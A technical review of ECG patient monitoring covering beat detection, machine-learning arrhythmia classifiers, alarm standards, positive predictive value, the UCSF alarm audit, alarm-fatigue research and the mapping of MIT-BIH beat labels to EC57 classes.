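# Safety and assurance of AI in medical monitoring: beat classification, alarm thresholds and clinical override

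## How a monitor turns a signal into an alarm

A patient monitor continuously measures a person's heartbeat, breathing, blood oxygen and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a measurement or a heart rhythm suggests danger. Intensive-care units keep one beside each bed. Smaller wearable recorders do some of the same work on hospital wards and at home. The main signal for both is the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Software finds the heartbeats in that trace, labels them, recognises dangerous rhythms and triggers the alarm. Older software follows rules that programmers wrote. Engineers build much of the newer software with machine learning, by fitting it to large numbers of recordings that experts have labelled.

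An accurate alarm does not help the patient if nobody hears it or if the nurse has learned to ignore it. A safety assessment therefore has to cover every step from the electrode on the skin to the person who responds.

### From electrode to response

Adhesive electrodes pick up voltages of about a thousandth of a volt. Different combinations of electrodes give different electrical views of the heart, called "leads"; a common hospital arrangement gets seven leads from five electrodes. The monitor amplifies the voltage, samples it a few hundred times a second and filters out as much as it can of the interference from movement, dried-out electrode gel and mains electricity.

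Next the software looks for the QRS complex, the sharp spike in the trace when the heart's lower chambers activate. The classical method is the Pan–Tompkins algorithm, which *Privacy-Preserving Electrocardiogram Monitoring for Intelligent Arrhythmia Detection* uses. A band-pass filter removes slow drift and fast noise, a differentiator brings out steep slopes, and an integrator sums the result over a short moving window, so that each spike becomes a single hump. The software marks a heartbeat where the hump crosses a threshold. The gaps between marks, called R-R intervals, give the heart rate.

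Errors in beat detection affect every later step. Missed beats make the heart seem to pause or stop, and noise counted as beats makes it seem to race. *Weighted Random Forests to Improve Arrhythmia Classification* defines a slow rhythm as under 40 beats a minute, a fast one as over 140, and asystole as at least four seconds without a heartbeat. These definitions look easy to program, but the paper points out that they work only on good signals. Some products therefore add a quality check. HeartKey, an ECG engine described in *A universal, high‐performance ECG signal processing engine to reduce clinical burden*, outputs a heart rate only when the signal is good enough. However, a monitor that withholds its output during noise also detects nothing in that time.

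Once the software has located the beats, it labels each one according to where in the heart it began, a step called beat classification. The most important label for alarms is the ventricular ectopic beat, which starts in the lower chambers outside the normal sequence and usually looks wide and early. The software then identifies the rhythm from the series of labels and the intervals between beats. For example, a bedside monitor might report ventricular tachycardia (VT), a fast and possibly life-threatening rhythm from the lower chambers, when six or more ventricular beats in a row arrive at 100 a minute or faster.

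IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarm systems, distinguishes between an alarm condition and an alarm signal. An alarm condition is the state in which the system has determined that a hazard may exist, and an alarm signal is the sound, light or message that announces it. According to the drafting committee's rationale, *Definition 3.1*, the wording for an alarm condition deliberately allows for the system being wrong, so the condition can exist when the patient faces no hazard. In the same rationale, the term "alarm limit", meaning the threshold that triggers an alarm condition, is broad enough to cover an algorithm with several inputs whose effective threshold shifts over time. The term can therefore apply to a machine-learned classifier as well as a fixed heart-rate limit.

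After the monitor raises an alarm, somebody has to notice it, judge it, and then treat the patient, press an electrode back into place or silence the sound. A dangerous event can be missed at any of these points. Even when the software correctly recognises VT, the patient may come to harm because the message went to a handset in an empty office. A "missed event" is therefore any important event that didn't reach someone able to act on it in time, wherever the failure occurred.

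### Where machine learning sits, and where rules remain

DeepRhythmAI, a program for ECGs that people record at home, uses machine learning for several steps between the signal and the rhythm label. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*. One neural network estimates, for every sample of the trace, the probability that a QRS complex is present and that the signal is readable. Ordinary thresholding turns those probabilities into beat positions. Six more networks label the beats, three trained to use a wide stretch of signal and three to use fine detail close to the beat, and the program averages their outputs. When more than two seconds pass between beats, the output of a separate network replaces that average. This network was trained on about 11,700 strips of real asystole or sinus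 arrest and 20,300 of noise or electrode faults. The program then translates the beat labels into rhythms.

Even here, the networks work alongside fixed numbers, such as the two-second switch and the study's definitions of a critical event: at least 10 seconds of VT at 120 beats a minute or more, or at least 3.5 seconds without a beat. Other designs can merge some of the steps. The home ECG patch in *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, a screening trial, uses a deep-learning algorithm to distinguish 13 abnormal rhythms, normal rhythm and noise. Technicians then review what it found.

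Machine learning is easiest to find in products that prepare findings for review. The US Food and Drug Administration, in its clearance of DeepRhythmAI (FDA (2025)), describes the output as advisory and excludes use in life-supporting systems and ECG alarm devices. Innolitics' *DeepRhythmAI* (2025) shows the same exclusion for a newer version, cleared in December 2025. VitalRhythm, a deep-learning program for a chest patch, is likewise for "non-urgent clinical decision-making" in non-critical settings, according to the summary that Innolitics reproduces. These limits apply to particular products and do not show that bedside monitors contain no machine learning. Research groups have also trained neural networks on intensive-care alarms. A buyer can check the statement of intended use to see whether a program is meant to drive a live alarm, since good results in reviewing recordings do not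 make it fit for that.

### Why a pulse can contradict an ECG

Bedside monitors usually have other signals available. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger or earlobe and derives blood oxygen from how much light the tissue absorbs. Its waveform also rises with each pulse. In many intensive-care patients, a catheter in an artery measures blood pressure beat by beat. Monitors commonly derive breathing from small changes in electrical resistance across the chest, measured through the ECG electrodes.

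The ECG senses electrical activity, whereas pulse sensors respond to the mechanical effect of the heartbeat. *State of the art of mobile health technologies use in clinical arrhythmia care* uses this distinction to classify the whole field. The two kinds of signal tend to fail for different reasons, so one can be used to check the other. For example, brushing one's teeth can shake the electrodes in a rhythm that looks very like VT. If the arterial pressure waveform still shows steady, normal pulses at the rate from before the disturbance, the ECG finding is almost certainly false. If the pressure collapses at the same moment, the finding is probably true and the patient needs help. *Robust detection of heartbeats using association models from blood pressure and EEG signals* notes that with a noisy ECG alone, it can be hard to tell a patient in serious trouble from a measurement fault.

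Checking the ECG against other signals has limits. Some patients in VT, especially at slower rates, still have a pulse, so a pulse does not by itself rule out VT. A flat oximeter trace may mean that the heart has stopped, the hand is cold or the probe has fallen off. The respiration signal is a poor check on the ECG because it comes through the same electrodes, so movement that distorts one often distorts the other.

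### Three settings

In intensive care, a nurse is usually within a few steps of the bedside, several signals are available, and a response can begin within seconds. This speed makes an immediate alarm worthwhile for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver without pumping and the patient can die within minutes.

Hospital telemetry serves patients who are well enough to leave the bed. They carry a small transmitter that sends their traces to a central station, where a technician or nurse may watch dozens of patients at once. The person who sees an alarm often cannot go to the patient, so the hospital needs a way to pass the alarm to someone who can. IEC (2014), a technical report on distributing alarms over hospital networks, illustrates some of the routes, including from the monitor to a central station and through the nurse-call system and telephone exchange to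 handsets. Each handover adds delay and another point where the message can fail to get through.

In mobile cardiac telemetry, a patient at home wears a recorder that sends suspected events, or the whole ECG, to a monitoring centre. The PocketECG system in *Sex differences in presentation of atrial fibrillation* transmits continuously; an algorithm labels every beat and technicians check the labels. The analysis is "near-real time", but the call to a clinician comes later. Mansour (2022), in *Letter from the Editor in Chief*, summarises a hospital's experience with such recorders on lower-risk COVID-19 inpatients. The care team learned of an arrhythmia on average 4 hours and 7 minutes after it occurred, with a range from 16 minutes to 22 hours. This is weak evidence for the usual delay, because it comes from one hospital during the pandemic and the patients were not at home. Still, a service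 with delays of that order cannot be relied on to rescue a patient in cardiac arrest. It is useful for diagnosis and for rhythms that can wait some hours for treatment.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the rarity of events

Three measures recur throughout the evaluation of monitors. Sensitivity is the share of true events that the system detects. Specificity is the share of event-free cases in which it correctly stays silent. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true:

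PPV = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

Staff experience the PPV as the share of alarms that are true, and it depends heavily on how rare the event is. Suppose a monitor judges the ECG in ten-second windows, which makes 8,640 windows a day. One window contains a true event, which the monitor catches. With a specificity of 99.9%, one in a thousand of the other 8,639 windows also triggers an alarm, which adds an average of 8.6 false alarms a day. Only one of the 9.6 alarms is true, so the PPV is about 10%, even though the monitor judges 99.9% of windows correctly.

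The table varies the assumptions, with every true event still caught.

| True events per patient | Specificity per window | False alarms per day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 99% | 86 | 1% |
| One a day | 99.9% | 8.6 | 10% |
| One a day | 99.99% | 0.9 | 54% |
| One in ten days | 99.9% | 8.6 | 1% |

Most monitored patients have far fewer than one life-threatening event a day, so the bottom row is more realistic than the example. In practice, false alarms also come in bursts, when a patient moves or an electrode works loose. The specificity figure means little without the window length. With five-second windows instead of ten-second ones, the same 99.9% gives about 17 false alarms a day, so it is safer to ask a supplier for the number of false alarms per patient per day.

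PPV measures what share of alarms are true, not what share are useful. A false alarm reports an event that did not occur, while a non-actionable alarm may be true but needs no response. An example is an alarm for a short run of VT that stops by itself in a patient whose doctors already know about it. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* sorts six rhythm alarms by how clearly they call for action. True ventricular fibrillation and asystole require immediate action, while the right response to VT, pauses and two slower ventricular rhythms is less clear. Better signals or a better classifier can reduce false alarms, but removing true alarms that need no response requires changing what the system alarms for.

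### Two harms and one threshold

A monitoring system can cause harm by missing an event or by sounding a needless alarm, whether false or non-actionable. Needless alarms take staff away from other patients, disturb sleep and, when frequent, cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond late or not at all.

Most detectors score how strongly the signal resembles a dangerous rhythm and trigger an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Scores for real events and noise overlap, so a threshold high enough to exclude most of the noise will also exclude some events. Over 100 days, the monitor above would encounter 100 true events and raise about 864 false alarms. If a higher threshold raised specificity to 99.99% and lowered sensitivity to 95%, false alarms would fall to about 86 and the PPV would rise from 10% to just over 50%, but the monitor would miss five true events. These figures are invented,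 but the trade-off is typical, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what the five missed events were. Changing the threshold alone generally cannot reduce both false alarms and missed events, but adding another lead or a pulse waveform can, because it better separates the scores for real events from those for noise.

Measured results show a similar exchange. Johnson and colleagues ran DeepRhythmAI on 14,606 home recordings that technicians had already analysed with older software, and had panels of cardiologists judge a sample of the events. For VT of 10 seconds or more, the results were:

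| | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRhythmAI | 98.0% | 98.2% | 27.2% |
| Technicians | 64.4% | 99.8% | 67.7% |

A difference of 1.6 percentage points in specificity went with a PPV less than half as high because the event was rare. Judging by the figures, about seven recordings in a thousand contained it. The study compared two ways of reading rather than one detector at two settings, so it does not prove that the technicians could have matched the software by being less strict. Both sensitivities may also be overstated, because the panels looked for VT only in strips that the software or the technicians had picked out, and events that both missed did not lower either figure. Medicalgorithmics, which makes the software, is also listed among the paper's affiliations.

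### Who decides what

The manufacturer, the hospital and clinicians share control over the balance between the two harms. IEC (2020), the current consolidated text of the alarm standard, expressly does not specify which circumstances start an alarm condition or what priority each condition receives, although standards for particular kinds of equipment may. The manufacturer chooses the algorithm, the factory settings and how far users can change them. The hospital decides which alarms sound on which ward, who receives them and which controls staff may alter. Clinicians adjust the limits for each patient, respond to alarms, and sometimes exercise clinical override by silencing an alarm or changing the system's output.

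Poor choices by one party tend to cause problems for the next. According to the standard's guidance, *A.1 General guidance*, setting alarm limits too close to acceptable values causes more needless alarms, and many operators then switch the alarm system off or move a limit so far out that it has no effect.

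## Measuring the alarm load and its effect on staff

A hospital can try to reduce needless alarms by changing alarm limits, buying better software or retraining nurses. The causes of alarms differ from unit to unit and determine which of these is worth the money, so an audit should come before any change. The audit also provides the baseline figures needed to tell later whether the change worked and how many true alarms it eliminated.

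The usual reference point is a 2013 study in which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) stored every alarm and waveform from 77 beds in five adult intensive-care units for the 31 days of March. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. *Patient characteristics associated with false arrhythmia alarms in intensive care*, a later analysis of the same data, gives the same total. The study covered one hospital using one manufacturer's monitors, and monitor software has changed since. Its method is still sound, and most of the steps below follow it.

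### How to audit a unit

The audit starts with a log of alarms, which networked monitors can send through a gateway to a database. Each record should include the bed, the alarm type and priority, the start and end times, whether the alarm made a sound, and the limits in force at that moment. The UCSF team logged silent text messages as well as audible alarms. Nurses notice these messages and have to decide whether to act on them, and some are early signs of a worse problem. For example, a noisy ECG on the UCSF monitors first produced the message "Artifact". If the noise continued, the monitor suspended all arrhythmia detection, including for lethal rhythms.

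The UCSF researchers matched alarms to patients using the hospital's transfer records, because they found that they could not trust the record numbers staff had typed into the monitors. They also removed the periods when a patient was away for surgery or a scan, which showed up as flat lines on all seven ECG leads.

The alarm rate also depends noticeably on which beds are counted. Dividing the UCSF total by all 77 beds and 31 days gives about 1,070 alarms per bed per day. The study's best-known figure, 187 audible alarms per bed per day, is based on the average number of occupied beds, 65.9. The table gives the total and audible counts on each basis.

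| Denominator | Days | All alarms per day | Audible alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 beds | 2,387 | 1,072 | 160 |
| Occupied beds (average 65.9) | 2,043 | 1,252 | 187 |
| Time on the monitor (48,173 hours) | 2,007 | 1,275 | 190 |

A unit that compares its alarm rate per installed bed with the published figure of 187 will look quieter than it is. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* sensibly defines a bed-day as one day of one occupied bed, and calculates the rate by dividing total alarms by total bed-days rather than averaging each patient's rate.

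Next, people who can read ECGs compare alarms with the stored waveforms. At UCSF, four nurse scientists did this after a ten-week course in electrocardiography and a three-hour session on the protocol. They looked at ten seconds of all seven leads, then at the other signals, and applied written rules for each alarm type. They counted an asystole alarm as true if arterial blood pressure fell to near zero at the same moment, or if the patient's record documented a cardiac arrest. They counted it as false if the pressure held, if any lead showed a QRS complex, or if a good oximeter signal showed pulses at the patient's usual rate. For 300 alarms that two people rated separately, the ratings agreed 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86.

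The protocol counted an alarm lasting more than 60 seconds as false if the medical record contained no sign that staff had noticed an emergency. This is reasonable for asystole, because a minute without a heartbeat is hard to overlook. But for a slower VT that the patient tolerated, the rule could classify a real event that staff missed as a false alarm, so anyone copying the protocol should reconsider it.

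Few hospitals can annotate every alarm. For an alarm type with a PPV near 10%, a random sample of 200 alarms gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, and a sample of 50 gives about eight. These margins assume that the alarms are independent, which is not true when one patient sets off hundreds of similar alarms. The auditor should therefore limit how many sampled alarms come from any one patient and report the patients with the most alarms separately. For rare and lethal rhythms, it is better to annotate every alarm.

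Waveforms show whether an alarm was true, but the auditor also needs to know whether it called for a response. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) gives definitions that other units can copy. A valid alarm correctly identifies the patient's physical state. An actionable alarm is a valid one that led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or that should have done so but went unseen or was misread. The last part of that definition keeps an emergency that everybody ignored from being counted as non-actionable.

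Bonafide and colleagues used video to see what staff did. Video is accurate but expensive, and *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* cites a cost of more than $300 per hour. That study saved money by using cheap computers programmed to take a picture every five seconds. Treatment records are cheaper still, but they omit anything staff did not write down.

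The audit should give four figures for each alarm type: alarms per occupied bed-day, the number that sounded, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the share that were actionable.

### What the UCSF audit found

Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 1,154,201 concerned the heart rhythm, 612,927 a vital sign outside its limits, and 791,632 a technical fault such as a loose electrode. Only 381,560, or 15%, made a sound. Ventricular ectopic beats, alone or in short runs, accounted for 854,901 alarms, most of which the hospital had set to appear as silent text.

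The annotators examined six kinds of rhythm alarm that the hospital considered important enough to sound.

| Alarm | Number | Patients | True | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 19 | 107 | 68% |
| Asystole | 792 | 113 | 260 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 183 | 502 | 13% |
| Pause (3 seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 140 | 272 | 12% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (50–100 a minute) | 4,361 | 99 | 224 | 5% |
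| Ventricular bradycardia (50 a minute or less) | 1,260 | 39 | 40 | 3% |
| All six | 12,671 | 250 | 1,405 | 11% |

The annotators judged 88.8% of these 12,671 alarms false and could not decide on 15 alarms. The later analysis gives a slightly higher share, 89.5%. The alarms were of six selected types and made up about 1% of the 1,154,201 arrhythmia alarms. Nobody checked the other 99%, so nobody knows how many of them were false.

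The six types also made up only about 3% of the alarms that sounded. Even if a perfect classifier had removed every false alarm in the table, roughly 97% of the unit's alarms would still have sounded. Counts somewhat understate how much these six types add to the noise, because the most urgent ones keep sounding until somebody silences them. Still, a hospital with a similar mix of alarms that buys a better arrhythmia algorithm should expect more believable rhythm alarms but little reduction in noise.

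One patient can distort even a large sample. A patient whose implanted device kept terminating repeated runs of VT produced 334 of the 502 true VT alarms. If that patient had no false VT alarms, the other patients had 168 true alarms and 3,352 false ones, a PPV of about 5% rather than the 13% in the table.

Only 12 of the 168 alarms were for VT that lasted 30 seconds or more, the minimum for which the guideline the researchers used recommends drug treatment in hospital. All 12 were life-threatening, and they came from six patients, five of whom died. Staff had to recognise these 12 among roughly 3,500 VT alarms, and a delay could be fatal.

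### The patients and settings behind the alarms

One patient accounted for 5,725 (45%) of the 12,671 annotated alarms, and two patients together accounted for 55%. The first patient had a bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction that widens the QRS complex, and the complexes were also small in six of the seven leads. The monitor repeatedly missed them and gave false alarms for a slowed or stopped heart, although the complexes in the seventh lead, on the chest, were large enough to detect. The same problem occurred in other patients. At least one lead showed a visible heartbeat in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms, so an algorithm that used every available lead could have avoided most of them.

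The software also mistook the wide complexes of patients with bundle branch block or a pacemaker for ventricular ectopic beats. The monitors had a setting that helped the software recognise paced beats, but nurses had switched it on for only a third of the patients with pacemakers.

Other alarms came from default limits that nobody had changed. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm from the upper chambers, and a heart rate of 130 to 135, while the monitor's upper limit was 130. Over six days the monitor gave 15,433 high-rate alarms and 15,296 alarms for the fibrillation, which staff already knew about, or about 211 alarms an hour in total. The nurse could have raised the rate limit and switched the fibrillation alarm to silent text.

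Poor signal quality was a smaller factor in false alarms than the researchers had expected. They rated the ECG as poor in only about 9% of the false rhythm alarms, and as good in three-quarters of all the alarms they annotated. A short burst of movement in an otherwise clean recording was enough to set off an alarm.

The later analysis found associations between high numbers of false alarms and age over 60, confusion, heart and lung diagnoses, bundle branch block, pacing and mechanical ventilation. Patients had between 0 and 7.7 false alarms per monitored hour. Because the rate varies so much between patients, a daily list of the few beds with the most alarms is an easy place to start, and a nurse can often fix the cause at the bedside.

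### Newer counts from other settings

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Of these, 339,961 were technical alarms, a much larger share than at UCSF. At the two busier hospitals, a typical monitor gave 14 or 15 clinical alarms a day and more than 80 technical ones, mostly because it could not read the oximeter, ECG or breathing signal. In these departments, better sensors and attachment would reduce alarms more than any change to the rhythm software.

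In a Kenyan neonatal unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 clinical alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. The median audible alarm lasted eight seconds, so many stopped before a nurse could have reached the cot. A short delay before the alarm sounds might remove a large share of them, but it has a drawback, which is covered in the section on thresholds and delays.

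These counts show that heavy alarm loads persist outside adult intensive care, but not whether alarms have become more accurate since 2013. Johansson and colleagues could not separate true alarms from false ones, and a count of oximeter alarms in newborns does not generalize to rhythm alarms in adults.

### What people mean by alarm fatigue

The case for reducing alarms rests mainly on alarm fatigue, but researchers do not agree on what it is. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many defined it only loosely or not at all. In their proposed working definition, repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms leads to sensory overload, emotional strain and reduced responsiveness, which raises the risk of late or inadequate responses.

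That is a fair summary of how people use the term, but it is awkward for research because it combines a cause (many alarms), a feeling (strain) and a behaviour (slow responses) that may not occur together. For example, one nurse can feel exhausted by alarms and still answer every one, while another may feel fine because she has stopped listening.

Methods of measuring alarm fatigue vary as well. Michels and colleagues count 27, but this total includes the same questionnaire nine times because nine studies used it. Sixteen of the 27 are questionnaires, and only six are observations or direct measurements. A high score means severe fatigue on some scales and little fatigue on others.

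*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (Hohenwallner, Ufelmann et al., 2025) reports a Munich survey in which the 59 nurses who gave complete answers averaged 17.7 points out of 36, which it describes as moderate to high fatigue. This score needs careful interpretation because four of the nine questions are about the ward rather than the nurse, for example whether staff regularly adjust alarm limits to the patient. A nurse on a badly organised ward would score higher without being any less responsive. Scores did not differ significantly by experience or working hours, but only six of these nurses had a year's experience or less, so the survey could easily have missed a difference by experience.

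Such surveys are still useful for learning what staff find hard. In Munich, only 11% of respondents said they regularly received updated instructions on handling alarms. A hospital can act on that answer without determining whether its nurses have alarm fatigue.

### Whether staff respond more slowly

Bonafide and colleagues measured response times to alarms by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in each patient's room. They timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come in or look through a window or door after a potentially critical alarm. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the general ward.

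Most of these alarms did not need a visit. In intensive care, 76% of the clinical alarms were valid but only 13% were actionable. On the ward, 39% were valid and 1% actionable. The difference was clearest for heart-rate alarms in intensive care, of which 95% were valid and 1% actionable.

To test for fatigue, the researchers counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours and sorted them into groups of fewer than 30, 30 to 79, and 80 or more. Nurses responded more slowly in each higher group, both in intensive care and on the ward, and this trend is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were.

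Workload is a serious alternative explanation, because busy periods produce more alarms and leave less time to answer them. *Correlations between monitor alarm workload and overall workload in Swedish emergency departments* found a correlation of 0.53 between the workload that staff attributed to alarms and their overall workload. Nurses' judgement may also play a part. After 80 useless alarms from one child, a nurse may expect the next to be useless too and finish giving another child's medicine first. That is a sensible response to a low PPV, but it is dangerous if the alarm is real.

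The same group's larger study, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), supports the idea that nurses discriminate between alarms. It covered 38 nurses and 100 children over 551 hours. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But nurses responded to the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* links faster responses to several circumstances, including an alarm for a lethal rhythm, having only one patient, being early in the shift, and having already answered an alarm that needed treatment. The overall median is therefore a poor guide to how quickly staff respond to emergencies.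 However, fifty events on one ward are too few to rule out an occasional delay long enough to harm a patient.

Results for adults in the Swedish emergency departments were similar. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms at the monitor after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. Johansson and colleagues estimated that an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the time for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. These times are a lower bound on the real response because they measure when staff pressed a button, not when they treated the patient. The estimates suggest that a heavy load mainly slows responses to alarms that staff consider less urgent. The priority label is therefore important, because staff will respond later to a dangerous event if the monitoring system gives it a low-priority alarm.

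### Whether patients come to harm

Slower responses to alarms do not necessarily lead to worse patient outcomes, and there is little direct evidence about outcomes. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies of how nurses manage alarms. The studies mostly measured alarm counts, fatigue scores and nurses' knowledge, and rarely measured patient outcomes. The review cautions against treating its findings as proof that these ways of managing alarms make patients safer.

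Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies and described deaths that occurred after staff had turned alarms off or failed to respond. These cases prove that such harm occurs, but they cannot show how common it is or how many deaths a unit would prevent by halving its alarms. The section on finding missed events discusses these cases further.

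*Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care* (Likos and Tanrıkulu, 2026) reports a survey of 175 neonatal and paediatric intensive-care nurses in Türkiye. Missed care means care that nurses delay or leave out, such as helping a child to move. Fatigue scores correlated weakly, at 0.21 to 0.27, with the reasons nurses gave for missed care, such as too few staff or poor communication. Fatigue therefore accounts for only 4% to 7% of the variation in those reasons. The correlations don't measure how often nurses missed care. Both sets of scores also come from the same nurses' answers on the same occasion, so a nurse who was unhappy with her unit might score high on both.

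Alarm load may still be harmful, but its effect on patient outcomes is hard to study. Among the 461 UCSF patients, 17 had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month, and ignored alarms would explain at most a few of these. A trial large enough to detect a difference would need many hospitals. Until somebody runs one, the fairest reading is that heavy alarm loads are associated with slower responses to some alarms, that ignored alarms have killed patients, and that nobody has measured how much a given reduction in alarms improves safety. A supplier who presents a drop in alarm counts as proof of greater safety is therefore claiming more than the research supports.

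### What better routines achieve

Several measures need no new algorithm. The simplest is electrode care: cleaning the skin, placing electrodes properly and replacing them daily. Ferreira and colleagues found that units doing this reported better signals and fewer technical alarms. Most of the evidence comes from single units that changed several things at once, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from electrode care. The audit can indicate how much a hospital would gain from it. Poor signals caused few of UCSF's false rhythm alarms, so fresh electrodes could not have removed many of them. The Swedish emergency departments had hundreds of thousands of technical alarms, which better electrode care might have reduced.

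Fitting limits to the patient can have a larger effect. In a paediatric unit that Ferreira and colleagues include, moving the heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15% cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43%. But in another of their nine studies, alarms increased after staff began to individualise the settings. This can happen because a limit that suits the patient is sometimes tighter than the one it replaces.

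Training helps somewhat. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before receiving a manual and 46.9% afterwards. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it, and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot project in a transplant and cardiac unit that combined a standard training session with new default settings, including a ten-second delay on oxygen alarms and the removal of several rhythm alarms. It concludes that these measures were not enough.

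Training fades, which is the argument for reminders. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, placed a laminated card called "Remind Me" beneath every monitor in one intensive-care unit in Istanbul. It prompted nurses to check the monitor and its settings, recognise the type of alarm and document what they did. After 15 days, response times were 15% to 23% shorter:

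| Alarm priority | Before | After | Control units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43.0 s | 35.2 s | 45.7 s, then 46.1 s |
| Medium | 35.5 s | 30.1 s | 56.5 s both times |
| High | 13.0 s | 10.0 s | no such alarms |

Fatigue scores also improved, from 68.7 to 74.9, where a higher score means less fatigue. The card costs almost nothing and a hospital loses little by trying it, but the study is weak evidence. The researchers did not assign units at random, and only one unit used the card. They observed each unit for just 24 hours before and 24 hours after, and charge nurses also gave occasional reminders. The control units started out much slower on medium-priority alarms, and their figures for those alarms were identical in both periods, down to the standard deviation, which is unusual for two separate days of observation. The high-priority result has no comparison because no high-priority alarms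 occurred in the control units. The time saved was between three and eight seconds, and the researchers did not follow the nurses beyond the 15 days to see whether they kept reading the card.

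## Mapping beat labels to the standard classes

Ventricular ectopic beats set off a third of the alarms in the UCSF audit, so hospitals have good reason to ask how well a monitor recognises them. Developers test this by running the software on recordings in which cardiologists have labelled every beat, then comparing the two sets of labels. The labels seldom correspond one to one. The best-known database has 19 beat symbols, while a monitor may report only "normal" and "ventricular". Developers therefore map both sets onto a few common classes before counting agreements, and a mistake in the mapping can make a classifier look better or worse than it is.

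### What EC57 asks for

The usual beat classes come from ANSI/AAMI EC57, a recommended practice from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body. The 1998 edition, *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement*, explains how to run an algorithm on public databases and report the results. It sets no pass mark, so a product tested in conformity with EC57 may still perform poorly. It covers algorithms rather than whole systems, and it excludes systems that rely on intensive work by a skilled user. A home-monitoring service whose technicians correct the labels therefore needs separate evidence for the combined performance of the algorithm and the technicians.

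The developer reports each recording separately and adds totals for each database. For every arrhythmia algorithm, the required figures include:

- sensitivity and PPV for detecting QRS complexes and for ventricular ectopic beats
- the same two figures for pairs, short runs and long runs of ventricular beats
- the error in heart rate
- how long the algorithm suspended its analysis, and which beats it missed in that time.

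EC57 requires results for supraventricular beats (those from above the lower chambers), atrial fibrillation and ventricular fibrillation only if the developer claims to detect them. It does not require a sensitivity figure for normal, fusion or unclassifiable beats. The five-class accuracy that many research papers quote is therefore not an EC57 result, even when the papers use the EC57 classes.

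The 2012 edition of AAMI's *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* is still in force, and the correct citation is ANSI/AAMI EC57:2012 (R2020). "R2020" marks a reaffirmation, which renews a standard's approval without rewriting it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) store lists the plain 2012 entry as "Historical" and the R2020 entry as "Most recent", which implies that no successor is on sale. The British Standards Institution also lists the reaffirmed version as current. The 1998 edition describes a rule that AAMI must reaffirm, revise or withdraw a document within five years. By that rule another review fell due in 2025, so a developer should check the listing before citing the standard.

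The definitions below come from the 1998 edition, which the free comparison software implements. The 2012 edition has the same main chapters, but anyone claiming conformity needs to check its exact wording.

### From 19 symbols to five classes

Most published tests use the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. According to its page on PhysioNet, the online archive that distributes it, the database holds 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people, made at Boston's Beth Israel Hospital between 1975 and 1979. The developers picked 23 recordings at random from a pool of about 4,000 and chose the rest to include less common but important arrhythmias, so the mix of beats does not match that of any real ward.

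PhysioNet publishes a key to the symbols. The source code of *bxb* (Moody, 1987), a program that compares two sets of labels beat by beat, contains the mapping. A premature beat comes earlier than expected, and an escape beat comes late, when a backup site in the heart fires after a pause. "Junctional" refers to the tissue between the upper and lower chambers. The table's counts are approximate and leave out four recordings from patients with pacemakers.

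| Class | MIT-BIH symbols | Beats in 44 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| N: not ectopic | N normal; L left bundle branch block; R right bundle branch block; B bundle branch block, side not given | 90,000 |
| S: supraventricular ectopic | A atrial premature; a atrial premature with abnormal conduction; J junctional premature; S other supraventricular premature or ectopic; e atrial escape; j junctional escape; n other supraventricular escape | 3,000 |
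| V: ventricular ectopic | V ventricular premature; r ventricular premature falling on the previous T wave; E ventricular escape | 7,000 |
| F: fusion | F fusion of ventricular and normal | 800 |
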